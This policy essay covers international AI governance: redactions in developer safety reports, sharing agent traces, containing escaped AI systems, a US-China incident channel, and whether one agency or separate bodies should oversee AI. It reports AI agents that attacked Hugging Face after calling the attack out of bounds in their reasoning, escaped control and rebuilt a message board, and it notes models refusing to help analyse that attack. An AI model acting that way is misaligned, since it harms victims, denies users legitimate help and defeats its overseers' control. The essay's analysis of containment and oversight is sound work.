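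Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any findings depended on the missing information. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Anthropic's concern about helping its competitors is plausible. A competitor would learn what to build next from a chart of which AI tools had sped up which kinds of research. But Anthropic would also want to hide that chart to protect its profits, and the public can't tell which motive mattered more. The redactions also make METR's judgement harder to question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

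According to the summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted material on this point. A government deciding whether to slow AI down would want to examine that material more than almost anything else in the report, because it would help predict what comes next.

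Even the published conclusion could affect a race, because rivals can learn from it how fast Anthropic is moving. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* presents a model in which revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. Anthropic kept its methods secret but allowed METR to publish the number most likely to alarm a competitor. Allowing publication was probably still right, since the public could hardly debate the pace of AI without that number.

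A report with no redactions may leave out just as much as a redacted one. Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

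### Agents' records and government tests

Delangue, of Hugging Face, wants much more disclosure than Anthropic allowed. In July he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for the traces of the agents that had attacked his company, so that people could study what had happened (Pérez, 2026, *El CEO de HuggingFace pide «transparencia radical» a OpenAI*). A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, which may include its written reasoning. Delangue's September proposal to the UN Security Council would make such sharing mandatory.

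Delangue told the council that similar incidents had happened inside leading AI companies months before the attack on Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents' role in an earlier incident at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. An early warning with a full trace might have helped Hugging Face prepare, if someone had recognised the intruder as an AI agent.

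Full traces also let outsiders check a company's explanation. METR's investigators could not have learned from a list of commands alone that many of OpenAI's agents had called the attack out of bounds in their reasoning before joining it. But a trace may contain stolen passwords, private data and working instructions for breaking into unpatched systems. Competitors could also train models on the reasoning, as in distillation. Developers should therefore have to give full traces to victims and accredited investigators, but publish them only after removing this material.

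The Information reported in early November that the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing leading models before release. A government has good reasons to hide some details of its tests. Developers who knew them could train their models to pass the tests, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise test for a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to create it.

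The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the questions in a test than to the rules around it. The US government could publish which models it tests, how long the tests take and what result would delay a release, and none of this would help anyone build a weapon. While the rules stay secret, other countries can't judge whether an American test is strict enough to rely on, and an international body can't copy them.

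### Disclosing only part of what is known

Under graded access, a few people see everything, a larger group sees a version with the most sensitive parts removed, and the public sees the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its review also discussed the redactions in the public version, so readers had an outside opinion on material they couldn't see.

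But they still had to trust METR, and a small group of reviewers can miss things that a thousand readers would catch. Graded access is even harder between rivals, because the Chinese government probably wouldn't trust an all-American group of reviewers, and American companies wouldn't want Chinese officials in it. Each person added to the group also makes a leak more likely.

Access can also depend on time. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works because the maker can usually fix the flaw by then. A misaligned model may have no known fix, so deadlines would suit commercial secrets better. Anthropic releases new models every few months, so evidence that would help a competitor today may be worth little in a year. An agency could make redactions expire unless the company showed that the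 information was still dangerous. The public would still see the evidence too late to influence decisions about the models it concerns.

Another compromise is to publish findings without the methods behind them. Two research teams had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in December 2011 a US advisory board asked them to leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. But other scientists needed those details to check the results and to watch for similar mutations in wild viruses, and governments had no quick way to share the details with only the people who needed them. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full.

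In AI, announcing a finding while withholding the details works better for warnings than for remedies. If developers learn that agents have escaped through a certain kind of software, they can act on the warning without knowing the exact commands the agents used. But if a company announces that it has found a way to make models honest and keeps the method secret, other developers can neither use the method nor check that it works.

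Inspectors may sometimes need only a yes-or-no answer. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. An instrument would measure a sealed container and show a green light if the container held at least an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, and a red light if not. They never put the system into use. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do something similar for AI by testing a secret model and releasing only the results.

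Each country would have to trust the equipment, which its rival might have rigged to give false answers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it openly and paying people to find flaws. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot to inspectors, since 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million. Countries would therefore want to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number, but inspectors who got a suspicious answer might then be unable to ask why.

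## When a rule is broken or a system escapes: punishment and containment

When inspectors catch a government breaking an AI rule, it can still change course, and a penalty gives it a reason to. An AI system outside its developer's control has no trade or reputation to lose, so somebody has to find every running copy and stop it, usually with help from the developer, who knows the system best. Fining the developer afterwards doesn't stop the system, though it may make other companies more careful.

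### How long punishment takes

Wasil and colleagues date Iran's secret nuclear programme, the Amad Plan, to the late 1990s and early 2000s. After it was exposed, governments took more than four years to agree on the first UN sanctions.

| Date | Event | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals secret nuclear sites | |
| September 2005 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has broken its obligations | 3 years, 1 month |
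| February 2006 | The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | 3 years, 6 months |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 4 years, 4 months |
| July 2015 | Iran agrees to limit its programme | Almost 13 years |

Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and for a while persuaded it to suspend uranium enrichment. The sanctions seem to have eventually helped, since Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 to have them lifted. It kept to the deal at first even after the United States left, but complied less as American sanctions tightened. An offender has little reason to comply if it doesn't believe compliance will end the penalty.

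The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure, for example by ending a country's access to foreign chips after a complaint unless members voted to continue it.

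Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that this happened even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. The remaining dispute was about Iran's intentions, which are much harder to inspect. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

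Brundage expects AI inspectors to have a similar "last mile" problem. They could track the ten largest data centres but might not learn that a company had disabled a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. He still likes the idea of an international agency, because most countries could accept some minimum rules and would feel less pressure to race if they knew others were following the same rules.

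Syria's punishment was also slow. In 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. According to Wasil, tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto.

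Russia has had even less to fear from the OPCW. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed its own sanctions. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate. Russia had lost its place on the organisation's 41-member Executive Council in an election months before the American finding, but it remained a member of the OPCW, though Wasil writes that it "lost its seat on the OPCW".

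These results came about because powerful governments protected the accused, or were the accused. A shortage of inspection powers doesn't explain them, since the OPCW can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. The United States and China could also protect the accused, or be the accused, in a case about AI.

### A response measured in hours

OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in five days, or about one every 25 seconds (one every 22 seconds using Hugging Face's corrected duration of four and a half days). At the slower rate, they could have taken more than five million actions between the exposure of Iran's nuclear programme and the first sanctions.

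The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because many agents shared the work and a single action in a break-in may achieve almost nothing. The time governments have before they can no longer prevent serious harm matters more. Nuclear experts speak of "breakout time", the time a country needs to get a nuclear weapon once it decides to build one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at about a year, which would have left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or seconds, though he accepts that the most dangerous activities might take months.

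Hugging Face cut off the agents about two days after they entered its production systems. A council of governments is unlikely to meet, weigh the evidence and agree on a response that quickly, so it would have to decide beforehand who may act and on what grounds.

A slow punishment can still deter other people. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He hadn't meant it to do damage, but it spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and distributed fixes within days.

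A court convicted Morris in 1990 and gave him probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. Prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to get into the computers without permission, not that he intended the damage. The conviction may have discouraged imitators, but it came long after the worm was gone. Within weeks of the worm, the US Defense Department's research agency had set up the first computer emergency response team, which was more useful than the conviction for handling the next emergency.

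### What a containment service would need

Most researchers have focused on preventing loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He proposes a framework that combines response and resilience. Response means containing the system and neutralising the threat, while resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

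In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined what governments and developers would need for detection, escalation and containment. They found no shared understanding of which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

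The first thing to arrange is notification. A warning that an agent has escaped is useful mainly if it helps the recipient find and stop it. The developer would need to say which model is involved, which accounts and passwords it has, which addresses it has used, what it seems to be trying to do, and how to shut it down. In a comparable 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to do everything it could to make its own weapon harmless.

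Governments also need a common way to describe how bad an incident is. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 0 to 7, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at 7. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* contains a scale for AI on which Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and people have few options for containing large-scale harm. By then it would be too late to start looking for telephone numbers, so the lower levels matter most. A scale would be more useful if each level triggered a definite action, as in this simple example:

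| What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks its rules inside a test environment | The developer stops it and keeps the records |
| Agents reach outside systems, but the developer can still stop them | The developer stops them and warns victims and other developers within hours |
| Copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control | Cloud companies in every affected country search for them and shut them down |
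| Copies spread faster than people can remove them | Governments isolate networks and protect power, water and hospitals |

The July incident would belong in the second row because OpenAI stopped its own machines and nobody had to search for copies of the model elsewhere.

Cutting off computing power becomes much harder in the third row. A copy of a leading model needs several powerful chips to run, which rules out most ordinary computers but leaves many rented ones. Cloud companies could search for accounts the developer had linked to the agents and for large jobs that no customer could explain. They would need legal authority to stop a job within minutes and protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes. Some jobs would be stopped by mistake, which might shut off a hospital's records, so customers would also need a quick way to restore service.

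After the agents were stopped, their victims would still have to replace stolen passwords, look for back doors and restore damaged data from clean copies. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, 15 real systems ran it, and somebody had to work out what it had done to each of them. Repairs can also fail if nobody understands what went wrong. After OpenAI rebuilt its crashed software in July, for example, the agents soon had a new message board.

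This work requires trained people, most of whom work for the companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of firms while the US government was trying to catch up. An international service could copy the IAEA, whose members register teams and equipment they are willing to send to a nuclear emergency. Its roster would include cloud engineers, security analysts and alignment researchers, with visas and confidentiality agreements settled in advance. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers, and including foreign governments would also test whether they could be reached in the middle of the night.

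Because the authorities need the developer's help during the emergency, any punishment may have to wait until it is over. If police seize a company's servers and question its night shift while the agents are still running, they may lose the help of the people most able to stop the agents. The service could instead require the company to preserve its logs, work with its engineers until the emergency ends, and leave penalties to investigators afterwards. If the developer refuses to help, the authorities would need the power to take over its computers at once, and somebody outside the company who knew how to operate them.

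### Options of last resort

The measures in the table's last row could themselves do enormous harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened to cause a catastrophe.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that might destroy electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover.

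Even an electromagnetic pulse might not destroy the AI. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive. The power grid would be more vulnerable, and people would need electricity and communications to keep fighting the system. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the option could make sense only if the AI threatened the survival of the US government or humanity, and perhaps not even then.

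A global internet shutdown would be less violent. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and translate website names into addresses, or physically disconnect key equipment. But the internet has many alternative routes, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would cut people off from essential services. Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the escaped system or compete with it for computing power. These programs would be more precise, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

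Vermeer doesn't expect any of the three to work reliably. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they wouldn't have global reach. With other countries' help, though, local measures could add up to a global response at a tiny fraction of the cost. A country acting alone has much worse options, which is a good reason for countries to plan together beforehand.

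### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a first step towards such planning in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent suggested the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry said this was the first time the two countries had held a dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks.

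After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold the next round of their dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel or what each side would tell the other.

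The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

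Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions three days earlier, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more ambitious result from the meeting than other accounts support. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the narrower commitment that Bessent singled out afterwards, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about the use of nuclear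 weapons, so the new commitment extends an existing one, but it does not address how the incident channel would work.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Until somebody publishes rules for the channel, it is more a promise than a service to rely on in an emergency. It could still be valuable, because officials who already know each other can deal with a crisis faster. But a channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

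Analysts expect only modest cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. An incident channel requires less of them than a slowdown would, since neither has to give up any work on AI. But each would have to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival, and might want to be sure of the facts before calling.

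### An accident or an attack

A victim may not be able to tell whether an AI system escaped or its home government sent it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials might react. In four sessions, participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they wanted a quick way to identify the source. Many also thought that if the agents were rogue, they might already have spread too far for any effective response.

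Suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory start to disrupt American power stations. The United States has to choose before it knows what happened:

| | It was an accident | It was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States retaliates** | It loses the help of the people who could stop the agents, and may start a war | It may deter another attack |
| **The United States cooperates** | Both countries can work to stop the agents | It shows the attacker how its defences work |

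Computer records might show which model was involved without showing who gave it instructions. The best evidence would be in the developer's logs, which a suspicious victim would have little reason to trust. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, even though both were American companies with every reason to cooperate. Two rival governments could do a lot of damage to each other during a delay that long.

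Past suspicions would also influence the choice. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Officials who already believe this would probably assume at first that an escaped Chinese system was another attack.

An early warning from the other government would help, especially if it came with the means to stop the agents. An attacker could send an apology, but handing over working passwords and shutdown instructions would ruin its attack. Suppose American officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect China to send working instructions within a day after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. If the instructions arrive in that time, the probability that it was an accident rises from 50% to about 89%. If they don't, it falls to about 18%. These percentages are invented, but they show why staying silent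 would be dangerous even for an innocent government.

A government's silence could also be innocent, because a company might have hidden the escape from it or nobody in the country might have noticed. A shared rule that governments should answer within a few hours, even if only to say they are investigating, would make a missing answer less ambiguous.

The commitment that Bessent described, not to launch major operations without a human, could also give a government a reason to blame any attack on an escaped system. Other countries could test this excuse by asking for the system's logs and watching whether the government tried to stop it. They could also hold the government responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions, without proving that it had ordered the attack.

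Sometimes a victim can act without first deciding whom to blame. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British territorial waters and began to spill oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no other government protested. International lawyers cite the case as an example of necessity, in which a state breaks a rule to deal with a grave and imminent danger. A country could use the same reasoning to defend shutting down an escaped system on foreign servers. But a working data centre in another country is a much more sensitive target than a wreck at sea, especially if other people's programs are running there.

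Military systems would be the hardest to deal with. To convince a rival that an attack was an accident, a government might have to reveal a secret AI system and explain what it can do and how to disable it. Some governments might prefer to keep the system secret and hope that the victim blames someone else.

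## One agency or separate bodies

A government that finds unknown AI agents in its power stations has to tell someone before it knows whether they escaped or a rival state sent them. It might call a single agency responsible for both misuse and loss of control, or it might have to choose between two bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and other treaties to examine how much of AI governance to put under one institution. They found that a central body would have more power and lower costs, but could be slow to set up and hard to change. They didn't compare misuse with loss of control, but most of their criteria apply to the choice between one agency and two.

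### Reasons for a single agency

When a TWA airliner exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, nobody knew the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated it as an accident while the FBI looked for a bomb, and the two argued over access to witnesses. The FBI stopped after 16 months without finding a crime, and the safety board eventually traced the explosion to a fuel tank. In 2000 Congress gave the safety board the lead in such cases unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chairman, finds signs of a deliberate crime. Two AI bodies could adopt a similar rule, but no official has the authority over both the United States and China needed to apply it.

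Both missions also need the same logs, chip records and experts. METR, a small organisation, investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and two international inspectorates would probably compete for the same few people. Cihon and colleagues add that every extra institution means more meetings and reports, which poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to afford.

Governments may also admit one team when they would refuse two. In September 2022 the IAEA sent a mission to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine. The mission examined the damage and the safety systems and carried out urgent safeguards checks. If separate organisations had handled safety and safeguards, each would have had to negotiate its own way across the front line.

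Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its members took decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues attribute the episode to there being many environmental treaties and no authority over them all. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when leading AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on the company. A body responsible only for misuse might have counted those refusals as a success.

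Separate bodies also risk forum shopping, in which a state takes its case to whichever institution suits it best. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, resisting a UN trade body's efforts to address it and eventually moving the subject to the World Trade Organization. With two AI bodies, a government that had broken a rule would have reason to call the breach an accident and report it to the more lenient body. Forum shopping can also help, as when campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines went elsewhere and got a treaty banning them. But Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves between forums, so the practice would probably favour the countries that an AI agency most needs to restrain.

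### Reasons for separation

Developers are less likely to report their errors to a body that can punish them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had this problem in 1975, when it invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous incidents and promised them some immunity. Many distrusted a scheme run by their own regulator, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA has no power over pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. It has since received roughly two million reports.

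The two missions also need different secrecy rules. Inspectors who suspect a hidden training run must not reveal what they know to the suspect, and some of their information may come from a spy agency that requires them to keep it secret. Safety staff who find a flaw in widely used software have to warn every developer, including those under suspicion. One organisation can have both sets of rules, but employees who aren't sure which applies will probably follow the stricter one. They could lose their careers over a leak, while nobody may ever find out that they failed to send a warning.

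In a single agency, a dispute over violations could also stop the safety work. In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended most of its technical aid to North Korea for obstructing nuclear inspections. North Korea left the agency three days later, which ended its membership for safety work as well. It might have stayed in a separate safety organisation if one had existed, though a government that isolated might well have left both.

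Cihon and colleagues worry more generally about what they call brittleness. If a single institution fails, everything it is responsible for suffers, and the failure may discourage governments from trying again. Lobbyists also need to influence only one body. Several bodies are less likely to fail at once, although a powerful country or company can afford to send people to all of them. A weaker body may also lack independence from a stronger one. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A small safety body might defer to a powerful misuse agency in the same way, for example by not exchanging research when the agency might dislike it.

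A combined agency would also take longer to create, because governments would have to agree on its most contentious powers before it could start its easier work. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. At that pace, talks that began in December 2026 would produce an AI agency at the end of 2037. Negotiations usually take longer with more members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

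Combining the two missions in one agency is a problem mainly because they call for different memberships. Almost any government could accept a duty to report accidents, and the reports are more useful if every country sends them. Few would accept surprise inspections of their laboratories, but these need to cover only the countries with the most capable AI. Cihon and colleagues doubt that one institution can have both strict rules and wide membership. The IAEA partly avoids this problem by letting states join without accepting full inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel are members, although all three have nuclear weapons and none has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

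### Overlapping bodies as the likelier outcome

Governments may never deliberately choose between one agency and separate bodies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the most likely result is a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in overall charge. Climate policy already works this way, with several treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and groups of cities.

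The paper gives three reasons to think such an arrangement suits AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time. Each can choose its own members, which might include companies as well as governments. And they can start with voluntary agreements while a treaty is out of reach. The drawbacks are that some problems may be left uncovered while several institutions duplicate work on others, and that rivals such as the United States and China can set up competing bodies.

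In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil opposes a general AI agency. He argues that even rival powers mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but that there is no such agreement about long-term AI risks. He would have existing UN bodies deal with AI in their own fields, such as arms control or human rights. That could work for some kinds of misuse, but no existing UN body checks whether a company can stop its own AI agents, so that work would probably not get done.

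By December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment forecast looks right. The UN has a scientific panel, national institutes test models, and the United States and China have promised each other an incident channel. Cihon and colleagues suggest judging such a collection by whether its bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps. The current bodies are doing badly at filling gaps, because none has the power to inspect a developer in another country. The forecast was about what governments would find easiest to build, so its accuracy is weak evidence that overlapping bodies will be enough.

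### What happened when governments divided regulators

People often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission as proof that one agency shouldn't have two missions. *Our History*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that a 1954 law told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were weak. Eventually even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that on 11 October 1974 President Ford signed a law that gave regulation to the new NRC and research to another agency.

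Congress separated promotion from regulation but kept safety and security together. *Office of Nuclear Safety and Safeguards*, a section of the U.S. Code, made one NRC office responsible both for licensing the handling of nuclear materials and for guarding them against theft and sabotage. The case is therefore a warning against an AI agency that both spreads the technology and polices it, as the IAEA does with nuclear power. It isn't an argument for assigning misuse and loss of control to separate bodies.

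The NRC's early record on security was poor. In 1977 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that some nuclear plants gave recruits as little as four hours' training before using them as guards, and that up to 48% of guards left in a year. GAO blamed differences between plants largely on the NRC's past failure to define the threats they had to withstand. Perhaps the NRC had focused mostly on accidents, but it was also only two years old and had inherited many of the plants. Congress had also asked whether the NRC needed its own security force. The NRC's *Security Agency Study* (1976) concluded that federal guards would be no more effective than well-trained private ones. This history is little guide to inspecting a suspected cheat, because the plants' owners were potential victims of theft and sabotage, not suspects.

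The change to the FAA in 1996 is even weaker evidence. Lunken recalls in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that May, killing 110 people, critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* reports that the transportation secretary asked Congress to give the agency "a single primary mission: safety". That October, *104th Congress Public Law 264* made safety and security the highest priorities and deleted some references to promoting aviation, but it still told the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. In their report on the bill, negotiators from both houses of the U.S. Congress wrote that they wanted to deal with any public perception of a conflict and didn't intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.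 The new wording is therefore unlikely to explain any later improvement in safety.

The same law is more useful as an example of one agency doing both kinds of work. It required the FAA to make unannounced inspections of airport security and allowed it to arrange anonymous tests, while another section protected safety information that people volunteered. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved aviation security to the new Transportation Security Administration and left safety with the FAA. The NRC responded to the attacks by setting up a security office and kept responsibility for both safety and security. Since aviation and nuclear regulation took opposite courses after the same attacks, neither is a clear model for AI.

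The IAEA has separate departments under one director general and one board. Its Department of Safeguards looks for signs that a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its Department of Nuclear Safety and Security deals with accidents, theft and sabotage. The work is therefore divided by whether the state itself is the suspect, not by whether somebody intends harm. In an AI agency divided the same way, safety staff could help a company protect its model weights from theft and keep its AI agents contained, while a different department looked for governments breaking the rules.

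The IAEA's history shows that safeguards and safety departments can survive in one organisation for decades, though North Korea's departure shows that disputes can still disrupt the safety work. Iran's conduct in June 2025 is more encouraging. It told the agency that radiation outside its nuclear sites hadn't risen, even while accusing the agency of bias that had helped to justify attacks on those sites. But this was good news, so Iran had less reason to withhold it. The IAEA also hasn't had to cope with accidents that spread in minutes, or with private companies that fear losing secrets to a competitor.

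### A barrier between reports and enforcement

One compromise is a single agency containing a reporting office with its own staff and computers. The office would receive accounts of accidents and near misses, help contain any system still running, and send out warnings with the names removed. Enforcement staff, the director and the governments on the board couldn't search its files or use a report as evidence. Otherwise, an American official on the board might read a Chinese company's account of its own accident.

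The 1996 aviation law is a partial model. It forbids the FAA to disclose volunteered safety information if the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage such reports and that withholding the information fits the agency's safety duties. The ban also covers any agency that receives the information from the FAA. But the section doesn't mention penalties, so a similar rule alone wouldn't reassure an AI developer who feared punishment by the regulator rather than publicity. Reports to NASA's scheme have more protection, because FAA rules forbid using them to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

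Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells the reporting office that an agent has escaped from a test and reached a customer's network. To help others find the agent, she includes the addresses of the machines it came from. They belong to a cluster of 6,000 chips that her company was supposed to declare and didn't. What happens next depends on the rule:

| Rule | Does she report? | The escaped agent | The hidden cluster |
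|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement staff see every report | Probably not | Others learn of it late | Stays hidden |
| Enforcement staff never learn of it | Probably | The office helps to stop it | Keeps running |
| Enforcement staff can't use the report, but may find the cluster by other means | Probably, with some hesitation | The office helps to stop it | Keeps running until inspectors find it |

The first rule fails on both counts. Under the second, the company can keep its cluster, and the reporting office could know about a forbidden training run but be unable to stop it. The third is better, but inspectors would have to prove that they hadn't been tipped off.

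Under the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States*, the US government can force a witness to testify if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything it leads to, against them. It can still prosecute the witness if it shows that its evidence came from elsewhere, so prosecutors sometimes seal what they already have before the witness speaks. AI inspectors could likewise regularly seal their list of suspicions, and choose sites for random visits in advance. If chip sales records had already pointed to the missing 6,000 chips, the engineer's report wouldn't protect the company. Nor could a company spoil the evidence by confessing just before an inspection.

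That still leaves a cluster that inspectors have no other way of finding. The agency could give the company 14 days to declare it in return for a smaller penalty, after which the reporting office would tell the inspectors. If the cluster was running something dangerous, the office would tell them at once. The engineer would keep her immunity either way. Each such exception gives the next engineer another reason to stay silent, so the agency would need to publish the exceptions beforehand and keep them few. An exception for every "serious" violation, for instance, would leave her unsure whether it covered her report.

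If a government owned the cluster, the plan would probably fail. The government might be able to move the chips within two weeks, and it could ignore the engineer's immunity even if the reporting office belonged to a separate organisation.

For ordinary companies, a separate reporting body may be worth the extra cost. Pilots who reported to NASA had to trust only that it would remove their names, whereas an AI developer reporting within a single agency would have to trust that two departments under the same director never shared information. Handling reports also takes far fewer staff than inspections, so moving it to a separate body would duplicate little. The inspectors for both dangers could stay in one agency and share site access and scarce experts, as long as the reporting body could call them in when necessary.
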